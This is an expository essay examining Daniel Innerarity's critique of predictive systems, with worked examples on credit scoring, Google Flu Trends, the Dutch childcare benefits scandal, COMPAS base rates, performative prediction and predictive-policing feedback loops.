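# Daniel Innerarity's argument that AI prediction projects the past onto the future

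## Innerarity, predictive systems and the texts in which he makes the argument

Daniel Innerarity is a Spanish political philosopher who argues that systems for predicting human behaviour project the past onto the future. Banks, police forces, welfare offices and online shops use such systems to estimate who will repay, offend, cheat or buy, based on records of what people have already done. Innerarity worries that a democracy relying too heavily on these systems will come to treat its future as a continuation of its past, even though its citizens are supposed to be able to decide otherwise.

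Innerarity is a professor of political philosophy at the University of the Basque Country and director of the Institute of Democratic Governance. In Florence, he holds a chair at the European University Institute devoted to AI and democracy. His book on what he calls complex democracy (Innerarity, 2020) is the culmination of a long project to develop a theory of how democracies can work in societies too complicated for anyone to survey. His criticism of prediction grew out of that project, and parts of the criticism are older than his interest in algorithms.

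### How a predictive system works

Predictive analytics uses statistical patterns in recorded data to estimate what people will do or what will happen next. In credit scoring, for example, a bank wants to know which loan applicants will fail to repay. It starts from its own files, perhaps 100,000 loans from the past ten years. Each file contains features of the borrower, such as income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode, and the outcome, meaning whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The system learns its patterns from these files, which are called the training data.

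The next step is to fit a rule that connects features to outcomes. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, gives every feature a weight and adds up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here the x's are the borrower's features and the b's are the weights. A second formula turns the sum into a probability of default between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Fitting means finding the weights that make the repayments and defaults in the files as probable as possible. If heavily indebted borrowers defaulted more often than borrowers who were otherwise like them, debt gets a positive weight. Newer methods use far more complex functions than a weighted sum, but the order of the steps is the same.

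When a new applicant comes in, the bank enters her features and obtains a score of, for instance, 0.08. This means that, if the rule is right, about 8 in every 100 borrowers with her features would default. Innerarity calls this kind of quantity a propensity, meaning the probability that a member of a category will behave in a certain way, as distinct from what that person has done.

The bank still needs a threshold to decide whether to lend to someone with an 8 percent risk of default. If a repaid loan earns it 100 euros and a default loses it 1,900, lending breaks even where p × 1,900 = (1 − p) × 100, with p the probability of default, which gives p = 0.05. A bank that cares only about profit turns her down. A public lender with a mandate to bring credit to poor districts could lend to her at the same score, and the training data cannot be used to determine which decision is right.

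Some features matter only as proxies, which are recorded traits that stand in for something the system cannot observe. An arrest, for example, can stand in for a crime. *Predicting the past* (Innerarity, 2023) takes an example from the US Federal Trade Commission, in which a credit company lowered a customer's limit because other people who shopped at the same stores had poor repayment records. Other companies reacted to a visit to a marriage counsellor because they inferred a possible divorce and a weaker household budget. Both inferences could be made about a customer who had never missed a payment.

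Innerarity accepts that extrapolating from past behaviour is useful in lending, consumption and disease forecasting, but he rejects extending the method to social life in general, and above all to politics.

### What he thought about the future before he wrote about algorithms

In *El futuro y sus enemigos* (2009), published in English as *The Future and Its Enemies* (2012), Innerarity treats the present as the future's chief enemy. He explains why most clearly in his undated essay *El futuro de las sociedades democráticas*, which has the same title as a chapter of the 2012 book. Elections take place about every four years, and governments put off any problem whose solution would not help them at the next one. Voters discount the future both because it is not yet here and because much of it belongs to other people. An ageing electorate is concerned about its pensions. People who do not yet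 exist cannot press their demands on a government as organised interests can.

Innerarity calls the result a "coalition of the living", which leaves public debt, nuclear waste and unfunded pension promises to people who cannot object. He finds it too abstract to say that each generation should leave the next one alone, a position Thomas Jefferson came close to when he compared successive generations to separate nations, none with the power to bind another. Generations overlap, and a society that refuses to think ahead still shapes the future, but without seeing how. Later people will have a choice only if somebody makes certain decisions now.

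Innerarity thinks societies have to anticipate the future, so he is not an opponent of foresight, though his later polemic against prediction can obscure this. He recalls the story in Genesis in which Joseph interprets Pharaoh's dreams and saves Egypt from famine. Modern societies have no Joseph, he writes, and must work out their view of the future together, through research and public deliberation, while acknowledging the uncertainty. Williston (2014), in a review of *The Future and its Enemies*, quotes the book's version of this point, that the question of what lies in store matters less than "what we are going to do". Williston also complains, fairly, that the book has too few examples, though Innerarity later found plenty in predictive systems.

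The other early strand concerns ignorance. In a conversation in Fundación Santillana's *En clave de educación* (2020), Innerarity remarked that he has long preferred to call the knowledge society a "sociedad del desconocimiento", a society of not-knowing. In his essay in *La Sociedad de la Ignorancia* (2009), he argues against the idea that the unknown steadily shrinks as knowledge grows. Science also produces ignorance, because each new technology raises questions about side effects that nobody had reason to ask before. Some of that ignorance is temporary and some is permanent, and often people cannot tell which. He thinks exact forecasts of complex systems such as the climate, the economy and human behaviour are becoming harder even as knowledge accumulates.

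In *La sociedad del desconocimiento*, Innerarity (2022) puts the same idea in more practical terms. He argues that some problems, perhaps the most important ones, have no solution and can only be postponed, reformulated or endured, but that people can still do a great deal without understanding everything. For the argument about prediction, this means that more data will not always help. A bank can learn more about an applicant's debts, but it cannot learn from ten years of loan files how borrowers behave in a kind of crisis that did not occur in those years.

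### The argument from 2023 to 2026

The fullest freely available statement of the argument is the 2023 article, which Innerarity published in *IDP*, a law and politics journal of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. It opens with a paradox. Predictions are right too often, because acting on a forecast can help to make it come true. They are also wrong too often, because they apply a pattern to individuals who may not fit it. Innerarity then names four things that he thinks predictive analytics leaves out, and arranges them in a table that serves as the skeleton of the whole argument. In brief, and in plainer words than his, it runs like this:

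| Level | How prediction proceeds | What goes missing | The mistake | What he wants restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Matching people to patterns | The singular person | Taking a proxy or pattern for the person | Personality |
| History | Looking for continuities | Breaks with the past | Treating events as one sequence | Unpredictability |
| Action | Pre-emption | New conduct | Confusing propensity with cause | Responsibility |
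| Democracy | Determinism | Choices | Giving probability the last word | The future |

The loan applicant's case illustrates the first three rows. At the level of the individual, the bank judges her by what people like her have done. At the level of history, it assumes that the next ten years will resemble the last ten. Pre-emption, in the third row, means acting against a predicted event as if it had already begun. The bank refuses her a loan because of a default that has not happened and might never have happened. The fourth row needs a broader example, since no single loan decision endangers democracy. It concerns contingency, the fact that political arrangements could be different and can be changed. Innerarity calls what is at stake there the open future, which citizens can still shape and past behaviour does not settle.

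Readers also have to accept more to agree with some rows than with others. The first two are mostly claims about what statistics can show, and a statistician could agree with much of them. The third is about justice, and it is a stronger objection in a criminal court than in a bank, because a court is supposed to punish people for their acts, while a lender has no duty to wait for an act before deciding. The fourth depends on a theory of democracy.

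Innerarity returns to the argument in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), which he wrote mostly while holding the Florence chair and finished at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, the home of the Frankfurt School. The section headings of Chapter 4, on prediction, follow the article's almost word for word, from forecasts that are right too often to the open future of democratic societies. The chapter adds one heading at the end, "El humanismo de la incertidumbre" (the humanism of uncertainty), for a section of about two pages. Urteaga (2026), in a review of the book, quotes two passages from the chapter's opening pages, and both closely match the article. The chapter therefore looks like a reworking of the 2023 text, at least in its plan and starting point.

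Urteaga explains that in the book Innerarity weighs three responses to the growing habit of handing human decisions to machines: a moratorium, codes of ethics, and the one he chooses, political criticism of the assumptions behind the technology.

The two texts differ on how predictive algorithms relate to earlier statistics. In the article, Innerarity argues that these algorithms continue the tradition of fortune-telling rather than the work of administrative statistics. In the introduction to the 2025 book, he places big data within the history of social statistics, going back to the states that began counting and classifying their populations intensively between 1820 and 1840. He adds there that digital technology also brings a qualitative break, so the two positions may be compatible. But the book's historical account is more careful, and the article's claim about fortune-telling is best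 read as a provocation.

The most recent text is Innerarity (2026), *El futuro de la democracia*. Its part on technology contains a section of about four pages called "Predecir el pasado" (predicting the past). The section before it is on the "democracy of recommendations", his name for government that infers what citizens want from their digital traces instead of asking them. In the introduction, Innerarity observes that societies keep failing to anticipate crises despite having plenty of predictive technology, and he lists the pandemic, Brexit and the current wars among the surprises. The emphasis here differs a little from that of the article, which is largely about systems that predict the ordinary conduct of individuals, often successfully. The surprises he lists are large, rare events that nobody would expect a credit score or a policing tool to foresee.

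### Three senses of "conservative"

In the article, Innerarity refers to the "conservatism" of predictive instruments. The word can mean three different things, and he moves between them without distinguishing them.

A system can be conservative because it relies on the future resembling the past. The bank's rule works for next year's applicants only if debt, income and postcode are still related to repayment as they were in the files. This is a point about method and accuracy, and it holds even if nobody acts on the score. Innerarity has this sense in mind when he writes that algorithms assume a stable world.

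Using a predictive system can also make the future resemble the past. Suppose the bank refuses loans to shopkeepers in a poor district because shopkeepers there have often defaulted. Without credit the shops do not grow, the district stays poor, and the same pattern appears in the next round of files. The refusals cause this, and a score the bank never used would not have had the same effect.

The third sense, favouring the existing social order, is political. For Innerarity, predictive analytics "confers prescriptive abilities to the status quo". The bank would be doing this if it treated the past distribution of defaults as a fair guide to who ought to have credit, without asking why one district was poorer to begin with. People who do this are making a value judgement, whether or not they notice.

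The three often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A forecast of a natural disaster may rest entirely on past regularities and have no effect on whether the disaster happens, and Innerarity sees little problem with prediction in such cases. A government could use the bank's default scores to decide which districts most need subsidised loans. The scores would still be based on the assumption that past patterns will continue, but the government would be using them to try to change those patterns. A prejudiced lender can also protect an old hierarchy without using a computer.

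The difference matters most where Innerarity's own wording is ambiguous. When he writes that algorithmic predictions "confirm what already exists", he could mean that they describe the present, prolong it or justify it. Statistics can support the first reading. The second needs evidence of what happened after somebody acted on a prediction, and the third needs an argument about what a just society owes its members. Someone who accepts that the bank's rule comes from old files has accepted only the first reading.

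## Why a system trained on past data expects more of the same

Old files describe the past, and it takes an argument to get from there to a claim about what a system will expect of the future. Innerarity's 2023 article contains one, though he never numbers the steps:

1. All data are records of the past.
2. A learning system extracts regularities from those records.
3. Anyone who applies the regularities to new cases assumes that the world will stay stable enough for them to hold.
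4. Societies sometimes break with their past, and people change their minds.
5. So the system will miss the breaks and the changes of mind, and will expect more of the same.

The first two steps are hardly controversial. For the third, Innerarity draws on Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Von Foerster held that social prediction works only as far as human circumstances are stable, and so only for activities too trivial to change. He used "trivial" in a technical sense. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input, so an observer can work out its rule by watching it. A non-trivial machine has an internal state that changes with each operation, so the same input may produce a different output next time. He mocked professional futurists for scenarios that keep the qualities of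 the present and change only the quantities, with more cars, wider highways and faster planes.

Innerarity allows exceptions for natural catastrophes, consumption and credit, where the future tends to resemble the past. The physics of storms doesn't change from year to year. Most people keep buying and repaying debts roughly as they did before, and a bank with thousands of borrowers can absorb the losses from those who stop paying.

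Rona-Tas (2020) made a very similar argument three years earlier in *Predicting the Future*, and he is more exact about where the assumption of stability comes in. Suppose the bank fits its rule to half of its files and checks it on the other half, as is usual. Both halves come from the same ten years, so a good result means that the bank has found a pattern within that period. The bank begins to forecast only when it enters a new applicant's details and assumes that the present will lead to the future as the distant past led to the recent past. Nobody would expect a system that recognises a Ford Escort in every photograph to predict what the Escort will look like in ten years. According to Rona-Tas, most lenders find financial data older than 18 months useless, which suggests they are aware of the problem.

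He also reports a meta-analysis from 2000 that is awkward for both men. It covered 136 studies that compared trained experts with statistical models at predicting outcomes such as job performance, business success and criminal recidivism, and the experts did better in only 6 percent of them. Experts also learn from the past, because nobody has experience of the future, so the first three steps of the argument apply to a loan officer as much as to the bank's software. David Hume made this point about all reasoning from experience in the eighteenth century. For the argument to count against machines in particular, people must be able to respond to a break with the past in some way that machines cannot.

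Rona-Tas replies by looking at what institutions do when a lot is at stake. Banks score small consumer loans by algorithm, but committees deliberate over large corporate ones. He attributes this partly to power, since good customers pay for the bank's mistakes in consumer lending, whereas a large corporate borrower has bargaining power.

### Google Flu Trends

The prediction of the 2009 swine flu was a failure and one of the clearest cases of a broken pattern, though Innerarity counts it as a success. He says that correlations between internet searches and purchases made it possible to predict the flu before an epidemic broke out, and he complains that people remember such successes and forget the failures.

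Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its engineers had compared 50 million common search queries with official figures from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that tracked the figures best. The system estimated current illness a week or two ahead of the official count, but did not forecast outbreaks. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that when a new flu virus spread in the spring of 2009, the system picked up about 3 percent of the excess illness that the official network recorded nationally, and about 2 percent in New York City.

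*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), by Cook, Conrad and colleagues from Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, traced the system's underestimate of flu in 2009 to a change in what people searched for. Queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48 percent of the system's search volume, and in 2009 people typed them less often than the amount of illness would have suggested. The virus also arrived in spring, while every outbreak in the training data was seasonal. Some queries that had matched past flu seasons had nothing to do with illness. Searches about high school basketball, for example, also rise in winter, and the engineers had to remove them by hand.

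Statisticians call this distribution shift, a change in the world that makes patterns learned from past data unreliable. It supports the third step of Innerarity's argument better than his own version of the story does. Later events fit his conclusion less well. Google refitted the system in September 2009 with data from the first wave, and its correlation with the official figures for that wave rose from 0.29 to 0.95, though the higher figure is inflated because the training data now included that wave. In the winter of 2012/13 the refitted system's estimate of excess illness was too high, at 2.7 times the official one according to Olson and colleagues. A system that assumes a stable world can therefore overestimate or underestimate when the world changes. Even a simple projection from three-week-old official counts did better than Google's system, though it is hard to think of a more conservative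 method.

### Types and individuals

Innerarity's criticism about individuals is separate from his criticism about time. He argues that even with more data, a system identifies only roles and types, not the particular person.

There is a statistical reason to agree with Innerarity. Suppose a bank has files on 100,000 past borrowers and records 20 yes-or-no features of each. Those features allow 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, so most combinations match no past borrower. To score a new applicant, the bank has to rely on people who resemble her in some respects and differ in others. Adding features describes her more closely but leaves fewer people like her. A complete description would fit only her, and the bank would then have no default rate to use until she had either repaid or defaulted.

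Judging by type is not necessarily a mistake, as Innerarity himself says in another 2023 article, *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa* (Innerarity, 2023). He considers an employer who believes that every candidate is a completely different case. This employer would have no grounds for choosing one candidate over another beforehand and could only hire people and watch how they behaved, which Innerarity calls absurd. He concludes that justice needs as much attention to the person as possible, but also as much grouping as the decision requires.

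Researchers can test how much of a life the types fail to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports one such test, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Then 160 teams predicted the outcomes the organisers had held back.

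The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well. The task was easier than real forecasting because the teams had to predict outcomes for children of the same generation as those whose outcomes they had seen.

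Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They divide the prediction error into two parts. No algorithm could remove the first part, because it comes from factors that the survey didn't measure or that arose after it. The second part arises because researchers have too few cases to learn the pattern well. They expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with large datasets and complex methods. This is good evidence for Innerarity's modesty about prediction but weaker evidence for his emphasis on human freedom, since a sudden illness in the family can make a forecast of a child's grades wrong, just as a change of heart can.

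### The Dutch benefits scandal

Innerarity has described the Dutch case more than once. The 2023 article describes a fraud-detection system that automatically classified errors on forms as attempted fraud, and so punished people for being bad at using a digital portal. In a UOC interview, *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he describes an algorithm that flagged migrants' language mistakes as fraud, and adds that a human would have understood the situation immediately.

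Official and investigative reports describe a larger role for people. The Dutch tax authorities introduced a risk classification model for childcare benefits in 2013. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators, and selected suspect applications for extra manual checks. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that selection immediately suspended a family's payments. Civil servants then reviewed the file but could not see why the model had scored it as risky, and they could label a parent a fraudster however small the error.

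Rules caused most of the families' financial ruin. Under an "all or nothing" approach, one missing signature or an incomplete personal contribution could cost a family its whole allowance, and the debt could run to tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than 3,000 euros, officials presumed intent or gross negligence and refused a payment plan. The benefits office had received 25 million euros for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. Courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The law had no hardship clause because the cabinet had rejected one before the scheme began, years before the office used a learning algorithm. The cabinet argued that an office with so many payments to make should operate like a machine.

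The inquiry emphasised rules partly because parliament had left risk profiles that included nationality out of its remit. The evidence against the model is strong on those profiles. Amnesty International describes a yes-or-no indicator for Dutch citizenship that gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores. The Dutch data protection authority found the processing of applicants' dual nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authorities 2.75 million euros, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. Innerarity's point about the forms also has support. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) summarises a second parliamentary inquiry, which found that digitisation and budget cuts had left people with less help in filling in forms, while stricter laws led to harsher action against innocent mistakes. NL Times' *Commission cites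 discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a state advisory body called for an end to such profiling.

The case therefore supports what Innerarity says about types, because nationality was used as a proxy for conduct. It gives much weaker support to the argument from past data, because officials applying the same rules to parents picked at random would have ruined many of them too.

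### COMPAS and unequal base rates

COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and prisons use to estimate whether someone will reoffend, is a better example of how inequality passes from records into predictions. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, for the ProPublica investigation *Machine Bias*. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Innerarity presents both positions in his article on algorithmic justice, but he omits the condition that the defendants have the same score, so the company appears to claim that black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate.

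Both sides could be right, as Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Her formula is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a group before anything is known about the individual. PPV is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend. Take two groups of 1,000 people and a tool that is equally reliable for both, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4:

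| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm in the first group as in the second. A tool can therefore pass on inherited inequality even when it treats everyone's score the same way. In practice, the base rate counts new arrests or charges, which are proxies for crime. If poverty raises the rate in one group, or the police arrest its members more readily, its law-abiding members are more likely to get false alarms.

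But the formula contains no reference to time. It would apply equally to a parole board that relied on intuition, or to a tool built with next year's records. A perfect predictor, with a PPV of 1, would have no false positives in either group. The disparity comes from imperfect prediction combined with unequal base rates, and the formula does not explain why the rates are unequal. It also does not show which kind of equality a court should want. Innerarity illustrates this well by comparing men and women. Women reoffend less, so a court determined to equalise the tool's impact on the two sexes would have to keep women in prison for longer.

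### Whether past data confine what a system can produce

Innerarity writes that whatever these systems can foresee is "already in some way anticipated in the past". Whether this is right depends on what "in some way" means. Learning from the past commits a system to old relations, but those relations can lead to new results. The bank's rule can score a borrower whose combination of features appears in none of its files. If debts climb above any level on record, the rule will apply the same relation between debt and default and forecast more defaults than the bank has ever seen. Similarly, astronomers can use old observations of the moon to predict an eclipse in a town that has never had one.

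In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had left open, though none of the texts they had learned from contained the proofs. In an interview with Silverio (2025), Innerarity said that machines are faster at routine and predictable tasks but help little with creative and inductive ones. That is no longer true of mathematics. He also said that machines do best on well-structured problems, where input and output are clear. This claim holds up better, because a proof has an unusually clear test of success. His division does not account for tasks like proving a theorem, which are both creative and well structured.

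Statisticians also have methods for a world that changes. In the easiest case the mix of people changes and the relations hold. If the bank opens branches in a region with younger borrowers, it can weight each old file by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how common borrowers with features x are in the new region, divided by how common they were in the old files. Young borrowers then count for more. The method breaks down if the old files contain no young borrowers, or if young people in the new region repay differently. In that event the bank has to wait for new outcomes and refit its rule, as Google did after the first wave of swine flu had passed.

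Causal modelling can sometimes use past data to forecast the effects of a deliberate break with the past. Suppose borrowers with savings accounts default less often. That correlation is enough for scoring applicants, but if thrifty people tend both to open accounts and to repay loans, it will mislead a government that plans to open an account for everyone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses different notation for the two cases. P(default | account) is the default rate among people who happen to have an account, and P(default | do(account)) is the rate if the government gave people accounts. With a correct diagram of what causes what, and the right variables on record, an analyst can sometimes estimate the second rate from old data before anyone has tried the policy. The diagram has to come partly from outside the data, though, and the analyst still assumes that the causes will keep working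 as they did, which is often safer than assuming that the correlations will hold.

Tests on real future events avoid Rona-Tas's objection that most "prediction" takes place inside the past. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models and people on events that have not yet happened. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and a constant answer of 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, which had already overtaken the general public. Extrapolating the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters in about November 2026. A gap that small makes it hard to maintain that people have some access to the future that past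 data deny to machines. But such tests cover only what somebody has already thought to ask about, and Innerarity's surprises, such as the pandemic, are often events that hardly anyone had considered.

Innerarity could give a better reply than the one about creativity. People change their behaviour when someone predicts it, while a mathematical conjecture stays true or false whatever a computer publishes about it. A borrower who learns that the bank expects her to default may pay off her debts to prove it wrong, or give up trying. In von Foerster's terms, she is a non-trivial machine, and the forecast is another input that changes her state. An analyst can include her reaction in the model if it resembles reactions already on record, but the borrower can learn about that model too and change her behaviour again.

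This reply defends the argument by changing it. The age of the data is no longer the main problem, since a forecast based on this morning's records could provoke the same reaction. The revised argument also applies only where a forecast reaches the people it concerns, or where someone acts on it. People changed their searches in 2009 because they were worried about a new virus, not because of Google's estimates. For changes like theirs, Innerarity can point only to ordinary distribution shift, which newer data can often correct, though not before the first errors.

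## How predictions change what they predict

When Innerarity complains that predictions are "too often right", he is referring to forecasts that come true because people or institutions act on them. He argues that using a forecast changes the world, so anyone who wants to keep being right has a reason to make the world more stable, and may do so without meaning to. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts, whether towards the forecast or away from it.

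### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton tells the story of a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. The withdrawals ruin the bank, so anyone who believed the rumour can cite the failure as proof.

In Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy has to be false at first. Innerarity uses the term more loosely, which makes sense for credit scoring. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that considers an applicant risky and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. The bank may have been partly right about her already. If she defaults, nobody can tell from her file how much the interest rate contributed.

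Merton's main example is better evidence than the bank, because some unions later reversed their policy. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, then took work from employers facing strikes. Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers.

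A forecast can also defeat itself, which Merton calls the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it up.

Innerarity adds measures that provoke the event they were meant to prevent, such as a military build-up that helps to start a war instead of deterring it, or repression that stirs up a revolt. He also counts successful prevention as a way for a prediction to be right, which stretches the word "right". If the police cancel a concert because they expect an attack and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or nobody may have planned one.

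To describe all these cases, he borrows the Italian sociologist Elena Esposito's phrase "present futures will shape the future present". A present future is the future as people picture it today, such as a bank's estimate that a quarter of a district's borrowers will default. The future present is the situation when that time arrives, including the effects of what people did because of the estimate. In *Omens and algorithms*, Kahn (2018) reports Esposito's view that algorithms can predict only a present future, not the slightly later one in which people have acted on the prediction. In *Unpredictability* (2020), Esposito attributes the problem less to missing data than to how available data affect people's attitude to the future.

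An algorithm may not have to leave out its own effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that treat the prediction as one cause of the outcome and estimate its influence. These methods need a record of past predictions and work best if somebody varied the predictions at random. Most institutions have no such data, so Esposito's description fits ordinary practice better than it fits what is technically possible.

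### Stable and optimal models

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change the economy. Economists found a partial answer in the 1950s. Let ŷ be a published forecast between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows. If R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, at least one forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ) and comes true despite being published. More than one forecast can do this. In Merton's story, a confident forecast that the bank was safe would also have come true.

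Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning. They write θ for the parameters of a model, such as the weights in a credit score, and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when somebody acts on that model. In ordinary machine learning the distribution is fixed. Here it depends on θ, and so does the model's average error, which they call performative risk:

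PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is one person's features and outcome, ℓ is the error the model makes on that person, and E is the average. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A stable model θₛ only has to do better than its rivals on the data it has itself produced:

θₛ minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

Their example is a biased coin, but the same reasoning applies to loans. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of borrowers in a poor district and a rich one. If the bank's forecasts had no effect, 26 percent of borrowers in the poor district and 14 percent in the rich one would default, an average of 20 percent. The bank forecasts 20 + θ percent for the poor district and 20 − θ percent for the rich one, and sets its interest rates accordingly. Each point of θ then moves each district's actual default rate a quarter of a point further from the average.

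The bank starts with θ = 6, which it learned from its old files. The real rates become 27.5 and 12.5 percent, so it refits its model with θ = 7.5. The rates move again, and the process settles at θ = 8, where the bank predicts 28 and 12 percent and observes exactly those rates. In general, if the natural gap from the average is μ and the strength of the feedback is ε, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε), which is 8 here, and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 12.

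A bank's forecasts match its files at the stable point, even though its own interest rates cause two of the 28 percentage points. The bank therefore has no reason, from its data, to doubt its model, even if a better one exists. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

With the optimal model, θ = 12, the bank predicts default rates of 32 and 8 percent, while the real rates are 29 and 11. Its forecasts for the districts are off by three points, but its average squared error on individual borrowers falls slightly, from 0.1536 to 0.1528, because defaults are now more concentrated in the poor district and so easier to predict. "Optimal" means only that this error is as small as possible, whether or not the result is good for the borrowers.

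Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of reducing error. If φ is the model now in use, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error under present conditions, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by changing people's behaviour, and reducing it is steering. When the bank moves from 8 to 12, the first term is 0.0016 higher than the old model's error, but steering lowers the error by 0.0024, so the total falls. This makes precise Innerarity's suspicion that a predictor can be right by making the world easier to predict.

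The suspicion is much weaker where the predictor has little power. The review describes a simple market model in which having just two firms with interchangeable services leaves neither able to steer its users. A borrower who can go to another bank is in a better position than someone who depends on the country's only welfare office.

Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if, among other conditions, small changes in the model have small enough effects on people. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that stable models need not exist, though an institution that picks at random from several models can still reach stability on average. Innerarity fears that people will try to make the world fit a forecast, but these results suggest that they may fail.

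### Patrols and their own records

Innerarity describes predictive policing as a vicious circle in which old arrests lead to new ones. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) built a simple model of one such circle in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In the model, one officer patrols one of two districts each day. If the officer finds a crime, it goes into the records, which determine where the officer goes next.

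Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 20 past records and B with 10. If the officer goes to each district in proportion to its records, A gets two thirds of the patrols. The next recorded crime then comes from A with a probability of 2/3, so A's expected share afterwards is

(2/3 × 21 + 1/3 × 20) / 31 = 2/3

The expected share never changes. In any single run, the share drifts before settling, typically between about 58 and 75 percent, but more patrols do not bring it closer to the true figure of one half. The officer finds plenty of crime in A and cannot learn that B has just as much.

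The result is worse if the officer always goes to the district with more records, because B then never gets another patrol. Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol, a commercial system, as working roughly like this, with officers going each day to the areas where it predicts the most crime.

Their correction leaves the prediction software alone and filters what goes into it. The more likely a patrol was, the more of its findings the police discard. With A getting two thirds of the patrols, they would drop two thirds of the crimes found there and one third of those found in B. A new record is then equally likely to come from either district. After 300 more records, the expected totals are:

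| Rule | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to records | 220 | 110 | 67% |
| Patrols always to the higher count | 320 | 10 | 97% |
| Patrols in proportion, with the correction | 170 | 160 | 52% |

Even when patrols are assigned proportionally, the model eventually sends all of them to the district with the higher crime rate. This happens even when the rates are as close as 10 and 11 percent. In a simulation of two areas using drug-crime data from Oakland, California, the area with more crime should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it. These are simulations, so they show what such a system would do under the model's assumptions, not what happened in any police force.

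Innerarity argues that discrimination of this kind is a property of big data methods, not a "bug", and that deleting suspect data cannot fix it. The correction counts against his view because it removes the feedback loop by deleting data. But someone must first understand that the records measure patrols as well as crime, which is close to the interpretive work he asks for.

The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record minor offences in A twice as readily as in B, A's share of the corrected records will settle at two thirds again. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution, which corrects only for where police patrol, may fail without this assumption.

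### Propensity and the presumption of innocence

Sending more patrols to a district is a fairly mild response to a forecast, but Innerarity's objection becomes more serious when the response targets a particular person. A court needs proof of what the person did, whereas a predictive system estimates how dangerous the person might be from the propensity of a category of people. Pre-emption treats people of a certain type as suspects and punishes them for something that nobody has done. Innerarity concludes that only the difference between the possible and the real, "between propensity and causality", can protect the presumption of innocence.

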